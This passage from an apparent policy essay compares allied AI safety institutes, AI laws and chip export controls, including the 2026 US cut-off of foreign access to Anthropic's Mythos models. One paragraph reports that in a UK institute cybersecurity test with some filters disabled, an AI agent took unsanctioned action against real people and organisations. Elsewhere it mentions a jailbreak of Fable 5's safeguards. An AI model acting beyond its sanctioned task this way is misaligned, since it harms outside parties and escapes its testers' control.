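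The country's main AI law, which parliament passed in May 2025, did not give the institute such powers either. As its full title suggests, the law mainly promotes the research, development and use of AI. It created a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and required the government to write a national AI plan. If someone uses AI improperly and violates people's rights, officials can investigate, then give the company guidance or advice. Companies have a duty to cooperate, but the law sets no fines for those that do not.

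The dangers it mentions are also fairly ordinary. Its examples of what improper use could cause are crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, and it has no special rules for the most powerful models. Japan endorsed the warnings of catastrophe at Bletchley and Seoul, but it has not turned them into legal duties for AI developers.

Japan's approach therefore has much in common with Washington's in 2025. Both governments wanted faster AI adoption, preferred voluntary standards and had a technical body that tests or studies models without regulating them. Japan kept the word "safety" and avoided Vance's hostile tone. That matters diplomatically, but it is weak evidence that Tokyo would accept large economic costs to prevent an AI catastrophe.

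### South Korea: a high threshold and small fines

South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside a state-funded electronics research institute, with plans for a staff of about 30. The country then went further than Japan with its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. The act gives the institute a legal basis and places duties on companies.

Some duties depend on how much computation was used to train a system, as in the EU. The South Korean government set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, and added conditions about how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. A company whose system meets the threshold and all the conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also have a way of monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report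 the results to the science ministry. When the Act took effect, the ministry said no model yet met the conditions.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which is trivial for the largest AI developers. The ministry also promised companies a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. It can order a company to stop or correct a violation, which may matter more in practice. Much of the Act concerns support for the AI industry, from data centres to training, and it exempts AI made solely for national defence or security.

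Korea's law, unlike Japan's, therefore accepts that very large models need special rules because of what they might do. But Korea wrote those rules to spare its own companies even modest costs, which is a reason to doubt that it would restrict chips out of concern for AI safety.

### Britain as the hard case

Britain falls between an America that dropped AI safety and the allies that kept it. Like the United States, it refused to sign the Paris declaration. When it renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, the government said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. But Britain kept funding the institute at about £66 million a year, and it has more than 100 technical staff.

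It cannot compel companies, which give it access to their models voluntarily. The experts behind the EU's safety chapter wanted the EU to learn from it. They noted that it had recruited leading specialists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind even though it "does not even have regulation to enforce". Its research also covers models that evade human control, a danger that the examples in the American centre's mandate do not include.

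The scale of UK AISI's testing has created some risks. Its *Incident Report* discloses that the institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, giving them access to the open internet and disabling some safety filters. In 10 of the runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute found the problem on 28 July 2026 and contained it within about an hour. The episode was embarrassing, but it is good evidence that the institute still tests for severe dangers.

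A government can drop the word "safety" and still do extensive safety work. The British institute probably knows more about dangerous capabilities than the Japanese one, which kept the word, though neither can stop a company from releasing a model.

### The network of institutes

These bodies have worked together since 21 November 2024, when ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In their mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), they said they would help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest solutions "in order to minimize harm". They planned to share research, conduct joint tests and agree on how to interpret the results, but did not plan to agree on restrictions.

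A year later the members met in San Diego and changed the name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, discusses trust, adoption and the science of measurement at length, but uses the word "safety" only in the old name. Every member accepted the change, including those whose institutes still had "safety" in their titles.

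The United States still takes part in the network. CAISI, its renamed institute, hosted the San Diego meeting, and the UK institute listed the United States as a member when the network met in Seoul in July 2026. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI takes part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", though the founding statement did not mention authoritarian influence.

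The technical work seems to have suffered less than the language. At the Seoul meeting the members completed their first joint guide, which covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and find out what a model can really do. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide builds on earlier publications, most notably one from NIST. Canada's institute also wrote about which details evaluators should keep secret, such as test data on chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. The members evidently still expect to test for these hazards, though they now call the work measurement.

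### The India summit

The governments also agreed more easily on a common text once it committed them to less. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the United States and Britain both endorsed the final declaration, a year after refusing to sign the one in Paris. ThePrint (2026) reported that China, Russia, Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the EU also endorsed it. *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (Daily Sabah, 2026) put the total at 86 countries and two international organisations. Vikaspedia, an Indian government portal, later reported 91 endorsers.

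The declaration calls for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" and for sharing the benefits widely, but contains no concrete commitments. Fortune (2026) described the summit as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Washington's signature therefore suggests that the allies no longer insisted on stronger language about danger as a condition for a common text. It does not show that Washington had returned to the position of Bletchley and Seoul.

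### Where the gap with Washington is real

The table compares the allied arrangements with CAISI under its 2025 mandate. It leaves out the executive order and model restrictions that Washington adopted in June 2026.

| | What officials can require of AI developers | Highest fine for developers of advanced models | Dangers named in the law or mandate | Say over exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Information, access to models, risk reduction, withdrawal from the EU market | 3 percent of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation | None |
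| South Korea | Risk management and reports, above 10^26 operations and further conditions | 30 million won | Serious effects on life, safety and basic rights | None |
| Japan | Cooperation, with no penalty for refusal | None | Crime, leaks of personal data, copyright infringement | None |
| Britain | Nothing: access is voluntary | None | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, serious crime | None |
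| United States (CAISI) | Nothing: agreements are voluntary | None | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | None, but it works with the office that runs chip controls |

US policy differs most from the EU's. The EU can compel the developers of the most advanced models to address catastrophic risks, while the United States had no federal law of that kind in 2025. South Korea's policy differs from Washington's in principle, but only slightly in practice. Japan and Britain differ from Washington mostly in vocabulary, and Britain's vocabulary moved towards Washington's. The phrase "more safety-minded" therefore covers allies with very different policies.

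Even the European lead in AI law looked less secure by late 2026. The United States had by then moved quickly to restrict two of Anthropic's models without a law as developed as the EU's, while the Commission had only raised the possibility of similar restrictions.

None of these allied AI bodies has a say over exports, so the allied officials who know most about AI's dangers do not decide whether a chipmaking tool may leave the country. The AI Office's tasks do not include exports, and its power to withdraw a model applies to what companies may offer inside the EU. The Dutch government decides what ASML may ship to China. In Japan, South Korea and Britain, the ministries responsible for trade issue export licences. Japan's institute comes closest, because the economy ministry that oversees its parent agency also licenses exports, but the institute has no vote on licences. Only CAISI has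 a formal link to the office that runs chip controls.

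## Whether the allied chip controls ever rested on AI safety

The officials who worry about AI catastrophe do not license exports, but their worry could still influence the governments they work for. Governments that agree on why a technology is dangerous should find it easier to agree on withholding it. If one of them stops giving that reason, the others may become less willing. Written out in steps, the argument that the split weakens chip coordination looks like this:

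1. Allied governments take part in the chip controls partly for a reason they share with Washington.
2. Before 2025, the risk of an AI catastrophe was such a reason.
3. Washington withdrew that reason in 2025.
4. No other shared reason fills the gap.
5. Coordination therefore weakens.

Washington did stop giving the reason, at least until 2026, since its case to allies in July 2025 was about China alone. But even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if American pressure is also too weak to keep the controls in place. A government can keep a control without agreeing with any reason for it, for example because it fears how Washington would react if it dropped the control.

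### The official reasons in 2022 and 2023

Each government had to explain its controls when it introduced them, so official documents show fairly directly whether AI catastrophe was a shared reason. The governments gave four kinds of reasons. Military use covers benefits to a buyer's armed forces or weapons programmes. Economic security covers dependence on foreign suppliers and the protection of a technological lead. Human rights covers surveillance and repression. AI risk covers harm that an advanced model could cause, or help someone cause, whoever built it.

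AI features prominently in the American rule of October 2022, but only as a tool of the Chinese state. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) says that officials considered the role of advanced chips in "enabling military modernization" and in "human rights abuses". It describes Chinese military systems that speed up decisions, planning and logistics, and AI surveillance tools that China uses to track its citizens.

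The officials also mentioned weapons of mass destruction, but their concern differed from that of the safety summits. The governments at Seoul feared that an AI model might help terrorists make a chemical or biological weapon. The bureau was worried about the computing power that a nuclear-armed state needs to simulate nuclear explosions and missile flight, a danger that would have existed without modern AI. It tightened the rules for 28 Chinese organisations and linked four of them to supercomputers believed to be in use for nuclear explosive work. It had put those four on the Entity List in 2015.

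Dutch ministers did not mention AI when they announced their controls. The main text is trade minister Schreinemacher's letter to parliament of 8 March 2023, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023), which set out three goals. WorldECR's *Dutch confirm additional semiconductor export controls* (2023) translates them into English. The first goal concerned military use: keeping Dutch goods from any "undesirable end use", for example by armed forces or in weapons of mass destruction. The other two concerned economic security: preventing "undesirable long-term strategic dependencies" and maintaining "Dutch technological leadership". The letter does not name China either. The explanatory memorandum to the decree, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2023) quotes, also emphasises military use: chips made with the listed tools "can make a crucial contribution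 to certain advanced military applications".

The Dutch cabinet adopted its goals on 18 December 2020, according to the government's December 2022 letter of the same title. That was nearly two years before Washington's controls and almost three years before the first safety summit, at Bletchley. AI appears once in the letter, where Schreinemacher describes the American measures and gives it as an example of a use for the restricted technology.

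Japan gave an even narrower reason. On 31 March 2023 the economy minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, told reporters that the 23 new items were "intended to prevent conversion to military applications", according to his ministry's transcript, METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023). Asked whether he had China in mind, he said that he had no particular country in mind and that Japan was not following the American measure. That denial is hard to take at face value, because he had also listed other countries' recent export controls among the things Japan had considered, and had discussed the plan with the United States and the Netherlands. CISTEC's *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), a summary from a Japanese centre for security trade controls, traces the measure to June 2021, when a government advisory committee recommended closer cooperation with like-minded states,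 and describes the new list as a first step.

Official texts are imperfect evidence of motives. EU law lets a member state add goods to its own control list only for public security or human rights, so the Dutch had a legal reason to phrase their case as they did. The December 2022 letter also had a confidential annex, and Schreinemacher declined to discuss other countries' positions in the talks, so someone may have raised AI catastrophe in private.

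All of these documents predate Bletchley, so the Dutch decision of September 2024 to require export licenses for older immersion machines is a fairer test. By then the Netherlands had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm. The new trade minister, Reinette Klever, still explained the decision in terms much like those of 2023. In the Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), she cited "reasons of security", technological advances and "the current geopolitical context". That makes it less likely that the catastrophic-risk rationale was missing in 2023 only because it was new.

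### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week, the Biden administration issued a rule for reasons familiar to the Bletchley signatories. In *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), published on 13 January, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that better AI models would help "malicious actors" develop chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and abuse human rights.

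The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences could give someone without expertise a protocol for making a weapon, and then help when an attempt failed. The bureau cited a US intelligence assessment that AI could "lower the barriers to entry for non-experts" and a Homeland Security finding that this applied to both states and non-state groups. This reason for the controls concerns AI risk, since a terrorist could misuse a capable model regardless of which country had trained it.

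The scope of the rule also suited that reason better than earlier controls did. It required licences for advanced chips in most of the world and worked in three parts:

- **Chips.** A set of allies and partners could buy without a licence. Most other countries each had an allocation. Officials would presume approval until the country's total reached it and then refuse. For countries under a US arms embargo, the presumption of denial remained.
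- **Model weights.** Weights are the numbers inside a model that training sets, so anyone who copies them has the model. The rule controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, beginning with those trained with 10^26 operations or more.
- **Security.** Foreign sites that stored the most advanced models had to meet conditions meant to prevent theft.

Large data-centre companies from the United States and certain allied countries could get one authorisation to build almost anywhere. In return, they had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in those countries and no more than 7 percent in any other single country.

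These limits make sense if the aim is to know where the computing power is and who is using it. But they also helped keep the United States ahead of its rivals. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the announcement that the United States had a responsibility to "preserve and extend American AI leadership", and that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and close allies. The rule did not limit what American developers could train at home, and it exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download. Those models would have been the main concern for someone worried mostly about amateurs with biological weapons, though export law can do little about a file that is already public. The announcement does not mention models that escape human control.

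The Bureau of Industry and Security did connect the rule to the safety institutes in one small way. Its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a page for companies, listed four public statements about the policy, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's speech at the launch of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. So the department that ran both the chip controls and the American institute saw them as related. Raimondo also had other reasons for the controls. Allen and Goldston quote her in December 2023, a month after Bletchley, saying of China's progress in AI and chips, "No way are we going to let them catch up."

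The Diffusion Rule never had much chance to influence allies. Companies did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and by then the Trump administration had announced that it would rescind the rule and had told officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The rule was also a purely American measure that exempted favoured allies without requiring them to pass anything similar, so no allied minister had to defend the rule's reasons in parliament.

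| | Military use | Economic security | Human rights | AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, October 2022 | China's armed forces and nuclear weapons | None given | Surveillance of citizens | None given |
| Netherlands, March 2023 | Military use and weapons of mass destruction | Dependence on others, and the Dutch technological lead | Only as a ground that EU law allows | None given |
| Japan, March 2023 | Conversion to military applications | None given | None given | None given |
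| United States, January 2025 | Weapons systems and adversaries' armed forces | American leadership in AI | Mass surveillance | Chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks by malicious actors |

Military use is the only reason that appears in every row. AI risk appears in the one rule that required nothing of the governments whose cooperation Washington most needed. Catastrophic AI risk was therefore very probably not a shared reason for the allied controls on chipmaking tools. Some evidence supports it as a reason for the controls on chips themselves, but only for the United States and only for a few months.

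### What held earlier coalitions together

Even if AI safety was never the allies' shared reason for chip controls, they might still need one. The closest precedent is CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies controlled technology exports to the Soviet Union during the Cold War. In *Economic Containment*, a study of cooperation within CoCom from 1949 to 1990, Mastanduno argues that the allies were much readier to withhold goods of clear military value than to join a broader campaign against the Soviet economy. Their shared view of the threat thus supported a fairly narrow control list, and Washington had trouble whenever it wanted a longer one.

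The early history of CoCom shows how hard it is to separate the allies' fear of the Soviet Union from American pressure as motives for export controls. West Germany joined soon after the Soviet blockade of Berlin, when that fear outweighed the worry that membership would make German reunification harder. But Western Europe also depended on American economic and military aid, which came to almost $6.3 billion in 1949 and which Washington could threaten to reduce. After 1955 the aid fell sharply while Western Europe's trade with the East was growing, so the allies had less to lose by disagreeing with Washington.

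One dispute in CoCom concerned China. After the Korean War began, the allies applied stricter controls to China than to the Soviet Union. Gray's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* revisits this "China differential" in light of current US policy. Britain abandoned the stricter list in 1957, although it stayed in CoCom and kept the controls that applied to both countries. It still regarded China as a communist adversary but no longer thought the extra restrictions were worth the lost trade.

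Research on sanctions gives pressure a larger role. Martin (1992), in *Coercive Cooperation*, argues that sanctions coalitions are often the result of coercion, because the government that most wants the sanctions brings the others in through "persuasion, threats, and promises". Martin tested her ideas on 99 cases of economic sanctions since 1945 and studied four in detail, including high-technology sanctions against the Soviet Union. The most important factor was whether the leading government could make a credible commitment. International institutions and the leader's willingness to bear costs of its own both helped it do so.

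If Martin is right, a coalition can work without a common motive. Her findings also suggest that an ally deciding whether to give up sales would care less about Vance's opinion of AI safety than about whether American companies were giving up sales too. On this view, if US export policy has drifted from its firm position on China, as David Feith complained, that is a more serious problem for coordination than the disappearance of the word "safety".

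American pressure on allies can also fail, as it did when the Reagan administration tried to stop European allies from helping to build a gas pipeline from Siberia. An essay in the American outlet War on the Rocks predicts that Washington will have similar trouble separating its partners from China, which is the largest export market for Australia and South Korea and the second largest for Japan. Washington has more leverage over chip tools than over trade in general, because the tools contain American parts and it can claim jurisdiction over them. Still, the pipeline case suggests that American pressure has limits when an ally has a lot of money at stake.

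None of this shows that broader coalitions achieve more. Drezner (2000) reports that repeated statistical tests found either no link or a negative one between cooperation among sanctioning states and the success of their sanctions. Export controls on chipmaking tools may be an exception. Most sanctions try to change a government's behaviour, while these controls try to keep it from getting the tools, so a single supplier that goes on selling can defeat them. In December 2024, Raimondo said she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff" from Japan, Korea or Europe (quoted in Allen and Goldston).

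### Whether fear of China, profit or pressure would be enough

Fear of China comes closest to explaining the allied controls on its own. The Dutch and Japanese governments had both begun to plan stricter technology controls before October 2022, and both gave military use as a reason. Neither named China, but *ASML, China, and Dutch national security interests* (Van der Putten, 2023) notes that observers widely understood the Dutch restrictions to be aimed at ASML's Chinese customers. The concern also outlasted the split. Bits&Chips reported that in 2026 the Dutch minister Sjoerdsma objected to Washington's methods but said his country shared American worries about sensitive technology reaching military users.

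However, a military reason justifies only the controls that a government thinks the military risk requires. Nishimura told reporters that if officials found no risk of military conversion, "exports will be permitted as usual". The Bureau of Industry and Security had argued in 2022 that such checks were unreliable in China, because Beijing deliberately combines civilian and military industry, which makes it hard to tell who will end up using an item. Washington therefore presumed denial for most applications, while Japan and the Netherlands continued to judge each case. The three governments disagreed over how far anyone can trust what Chinese customers say about themselves, and a shared warning about AI catastrophe would not have settled that.

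Commercial advantage alone is a weak explanation for the controls, since they cost the exporting country sales. China took around 30 percent of Japan's exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023, according to a reporter who questioned Nishimura. The Dutch goals of avoiding dependence and keeping a technological lead do give a commercial reason to withhold the best machines from future competitors. But Schreinemacher also wrote that the cabinet had chosen its controls "surgically" to avoid unnecessary disruption and take account of fair competition between countries. A company that must give up a sale wants its foreign rivals to give it up too. Commercial interest therefore gives governments a reason to coordinate the controls they have, but little reason to adopt them in the first place.

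The way Washington described its aims may have made this harder. The White House wrote in July 2025 that "the United States and its allies" had to win the AI race. But on its *AI Action Plan* website, the government left out the allies, writing that "our Nation will win" and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits. An ally can share Washington's fear of Chinese weapons but has less reason to share the goal of American dominance, especially if its own companies hope to compete.

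American pressure clearly had some effect from the start. In December 2022 Schreinemacher called the US measures unilateral and noted that they affected Dutch companies through their American subsidiaries and staff. She mainly wanted to clear up uncertainty for these companies. Three months later she announced Dutch controls and wrote that talks with international partners had also shown a need for them. The letters don't show whether she had been persuaded or wanted to make the best of rules that would reach Dutch companies anyway.

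Pressure alone can extend American law to a foreign machine, but it is less effective at getting a foreign government to investigate, share information and refuse licences willingly. Sjoerdsma called "cooperation by force" undesirable for the Netherlands. None of the three motives would probably have produced the existing controls alone, but together they appear to have done so, without much help from AI safety. The premise that nothing else can take the place of AI safety is therefore false for the controls that allies already have. It could still be true for much broader ones, such as a ban on all immersion DUV machines for China, where the military reason is weaker and the lost sales are larger.

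### The value of a reason that names no country

The best way to defend the original argument is to concede most of this. Safety may never have been an official reason for allied controls, but it could have become one, and Washington gave up that possibility.

Allied governments wanted reasons that did not single out China. Japan applied its list to all regions, and Nishimura twice declined to say that China was the target. A Dutch newspaper reported in March 2023 that China had warned the cabinet over ASML, and a parliamentary committee asked for a response. Schreinemacher called the measures "landen-neutrale", or country-neutral, in the Dutch government's letter of 21 April 2023. Allen and Goldston write that Chinese officials repeatedly threatened countries that were considering joining the US controls. A minister who cites a general danger gives Beijing less of a pretext to retaliate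 and makes the controls easier for a divided parliament to support.

The danger of catastrophic AI is well suited to this because it does not depend on the country. It could also justify controls that are hard to justify on military grounds. For example, DeepSeek, a commercial Chinese developer, trained its R1 model on Nvidia H800 chips, which the United States did not restrict until October 2023. R1 performed so well that the Nasdaq index fell 3.1 percent in a day. A Dutch official may find no clear answer on whether such a company supplies the Chinese army, but the danger of anyone training very powerful models without safeguards is a reason to act either way.

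But allies already had a country-neutral reason for the controls, military use, and they cited it. A safety reason would also have committed Washington to more than it wanted. If a model is equally dangerous whoever builds it, allies could reasonably ask for limits on American developers, and a Chinese developer with good safeguards could reasonably ask for chips. Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration offered allies those terms. The Diffusion Rule came closest, but it did not restrict training in the United States.

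There is also little sign that allied ministers were waiting for such a reason. In May 2025, three months after Paris, four Dutch ministers and a state secretary wrote to parliament about chip policy. The Dutch government's *Brief van de ministers van Economische Zaken, van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2025) opens with a list of things that need chips, with AI between communication and food production. That opening presents AI as one more use for chips and doesn't mention the dangers that EU law had just begun to regulate, though the ministers were free to make that connection whatever Washington thought.

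The loss of AI safety as a justification therefore probably mattered a little, mainly for future controls on civilian AI development. How much it mattered depends on whether an allied government would ever have made a real sacrifice for AI safety, and no case from before 2025 shows one doing so.

### Allied lists before and after Paris

If safety language had helped hold the controls together, allied control lists should have grown more slowly after February 2025, or shrunk. The Netherlands and Japan are the best cases to compare, since both had been adding to their 2023 lists. The Dutch government decided on an extension in January 2025 that took effect on 1 April, seven weeks after Vance's speech, so it falls after the split only by its effective date.

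In June 2025 the Commerce Department's Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that other countries could not be allowed to "undermine US export controls by backfilling", and he threatened unilateral action if the Netherlands, Japan and others did not comply. *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* (Van Gerven, 2025) reported the remarks and noted that the Dutch had steadily tightened their rules. In 2026, Bits&Chips wrote that ASML's sales of immersion DUV machines to China were still only partly restricted. The Dutch controls had survived but fell short of what Washington wanted. They had also fallen short in February 2023, when Kevin Wolf told the Senate what the deal with the Dutch and Japanese left out.

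A long pause in new Dutch controls after April 2025 would do little to prove a change in policy. Dutch controls took effect in September 2023, September 2024 and April 2025, an average of one step every nine or ten months. If steps came at random at that rate, a full year would pass without one more than a quarter of the time, even with no change in policy. Governments do not act at random, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

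The effect of the safety split is also hard to isolate because trade policy changed at the same time. In April 2025 Washington announced high tariffs on imports from the EU, Japan and South Korea, among many others, and China began to require licences for exports of several rare earths, metals that many high-tech manufacturers need. An ally might tighten its chip controls to get lower tariffs, refuse to out of resentment, or hold back for fear of losing Chinese supplies. Any of these could produce a change in the control lists that looks like an effect of the safety split, or hide a real one.

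Comparing allies avoids part of this problem, because tariffs and the Chinese restrictions affected both the Netherlands and Japan. If the loss of safety language mattered, Dutch cooperation should have suffered more, since the EU kept a demanding law on catastrophic AI risk while Japan relied mostly on advice. Kessler named both countries in the same complaint, which is mild evidence against the argument. However, Japan depends on American forces for its defence against China and the Netherlands does not, and with only two countries there is no good way to adjust for that difference.

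## The US return to AI danger in 2026 and the cut-off of allied users

Washington began warning about AI again in the spring of 2026. By mid-June the Trump administration, which had opposed almost all AI regulation, had barred all foreigners from using two American models. This makes 2026 a second test of whether a shared worry about AI brings allies closer. If allies became less willing to cooperate because Washington stopped warning about AI, they should have become more willing when it resumed. The test is imperfect because the renewed warnings came with a measure that hurt the allies.

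### Mythos and the voluntary review

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, it reportedly found weaknesses in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades. Anthropic considered it too dangerous to release publicly and, under a programme called Project Glasswing, gave it only to the US government and a few dozen security vendors and large technology companies, so that they could repair their systems first.

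Some allies were already unhappy at this stage. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, Kerry (2026) reports hearing foreign diplomats complain that Glasswing initially admitted only American participants. Anthropic chose this restriction and soon began to widen the group. In early June, after weeks of negotiation, it offered the EU access, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

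On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It invites developers of the most capable models to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, so that officials can look for dangerous cyber abilities and other threats to national security. Chatham House reports that lobbying shortened the period from 90 days. The review is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out reading it as a mandatory licensing scheme.

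The AI Action Plan of 2025 had also proposed testing models together with their developers, but without a set period before release. The new system is more ambitious and more secretive. The threshold for which models it covers is classified, as the British defence institute RUSI points out in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, whereas the EU's AI Office works under published law. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

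### Eighteen days in June

A week after the order, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards for public use. Security researchers at Amazon then reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. About a day later, on Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, which from then on needed a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

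Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer. The company said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, although the order was about foreigners. *The Lesson for Canada in the Anthropic Ban* (Chattopadhyay, 2026) quotes the company's statement: "We must abruptly disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all our customers."

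On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order to let "certain trusted partners" and their foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's foreign employees. These partners were all American companies and agencies. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide.

The government also asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6, which went only to a small group of partners on 26 June and did not get approval for a broad launch until July. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that all this amounts to a de facto licensing system.

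The two cases imply somewhat different ideas of the danger. The limits on GPT-5.6 kept it from most Americans as well as from foreigners, so officials were treating a powerful model as risky in almost anyone's hands. This view is closer to the Bletchley Declaration than anything in the AI Action Plan is. The letter to Anthropic sorted users by nationality.

### When using a model counts as an export

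Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are hosted models, which run on the developer's servers. Customers send requests over the internet but never receive a copy of the model. Export law mostly deals with things that change hands, such as a machine, a chip or a file of technical data. It also treats an American company as having exported controlled technology if it shares that technology with a foreign national inside the United States, which is known as a "deemed export". Lutnick's letter treated access to a hosted model as a release of technology in this sense.

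Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the Commerce Department took two new legal steps by treating a model itself as controlled technology and access to a model as an export. Even the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule had covered only model weights. In three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website, the department's export-control bureau had advised that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code.

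Congress was meanwhile considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give the bureau authority over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought the bureau did not yet have that authority. Rasser cites a simpler objection from a *Harvard Law Review* analysis, which is that the software never leaves the country when a foreigner prompts a model on an American server.

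Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One, in a 2018 export-control statute, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets officials require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the fear of diversion had a factual basis, given the models' hacking abilities, but it knows of no precedent for using these provisions to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

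Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. Anthropic chose to negotiate, and the restrictions ended a week after the suit began.

The order limited access to models and left chips alone. But the legal argument could matter a good deal for chips, because companies can rent computing power remotely, much as they use a hosted model. Mayer Brown warns that if the bureau already has power over remote access, it could regulate many activities that export controls have not covered before. On that reading, a data centre in an allied country might need American permission for its customers as well as its chips. In November the Commerce Department did restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres that rent out computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military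 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

### How allied governments responded

Britain tried hardest to get an exemption. Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the letter lobbying the White House and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. An administration official said that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical", according to the *New York Post*'s *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026). City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that any reversal was more likely to apply globally than to Britain alone, and the reversal did apply globally. These accounts rest on anonymous sources, but they agree with one another and with the outcome.

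Britain did not get an exemption, although it was in some ways the ally best placed to ask for one. Like the US, it had refused to sign the Paris declaration, and its language on AI had moved closer to Washington's.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reacted fairly mildly, telling reporters in Ireland on 14 June that "nobody's done anything wrong in this situation", according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). But he thought Canada and others would be doing something wrong if they did not "build out and diversify".

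The EU lost its access to Mythos days after Anthropic offered it. Commissioner Virkkunen called the cut-off "another wake-up call" for Europe. The EU's AI Act, which lets officials take a dangerous model off the European market, was little help in getting Mythos back.

Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands lost access on the same terms. Lutnick's letter applied equally to allies and rivals, so an engineer at ASML or Tokyo Electron needed a licence just as one at Huawei did. Washington depends on the Dutch and Japanese governments to keep chipmaking tools from Huawei.

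The G7 met at Evian in France a few days after the letter. RUSI reports that European leaders met Trump, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and other AI executives there, but did not discuss the directive and reached no firm conclusion. According to Chatham House, governments also tried at the summit to negotiate a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models.

The allied complaints were mostly about dependence on the United States. Starmer wanted access restored, while Carney and Virkkunen wanted alternatives, which encouraged plans for independent AI capacity in Europe and elsewhere. Despite the anger, European governments were signing Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure AI supply chains, in the same weeks.

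In a smaller setback for Britain, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first letting the UK's AI Security Institute test it, although it had given access to similar American organisations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports concern inside the British government and the institute. Both articles draw on the *Financial Times* and describe the decision as Anthropic's, so it is weaker evidence about Washington than the June order. Still, American developers now had strong reasons to put their own government first. RUSI notes that giving US officials early access can help a company win contracts, and after June every developer knew how damaging a dispute with the Commerce Department could be.

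### Whether the order was justified

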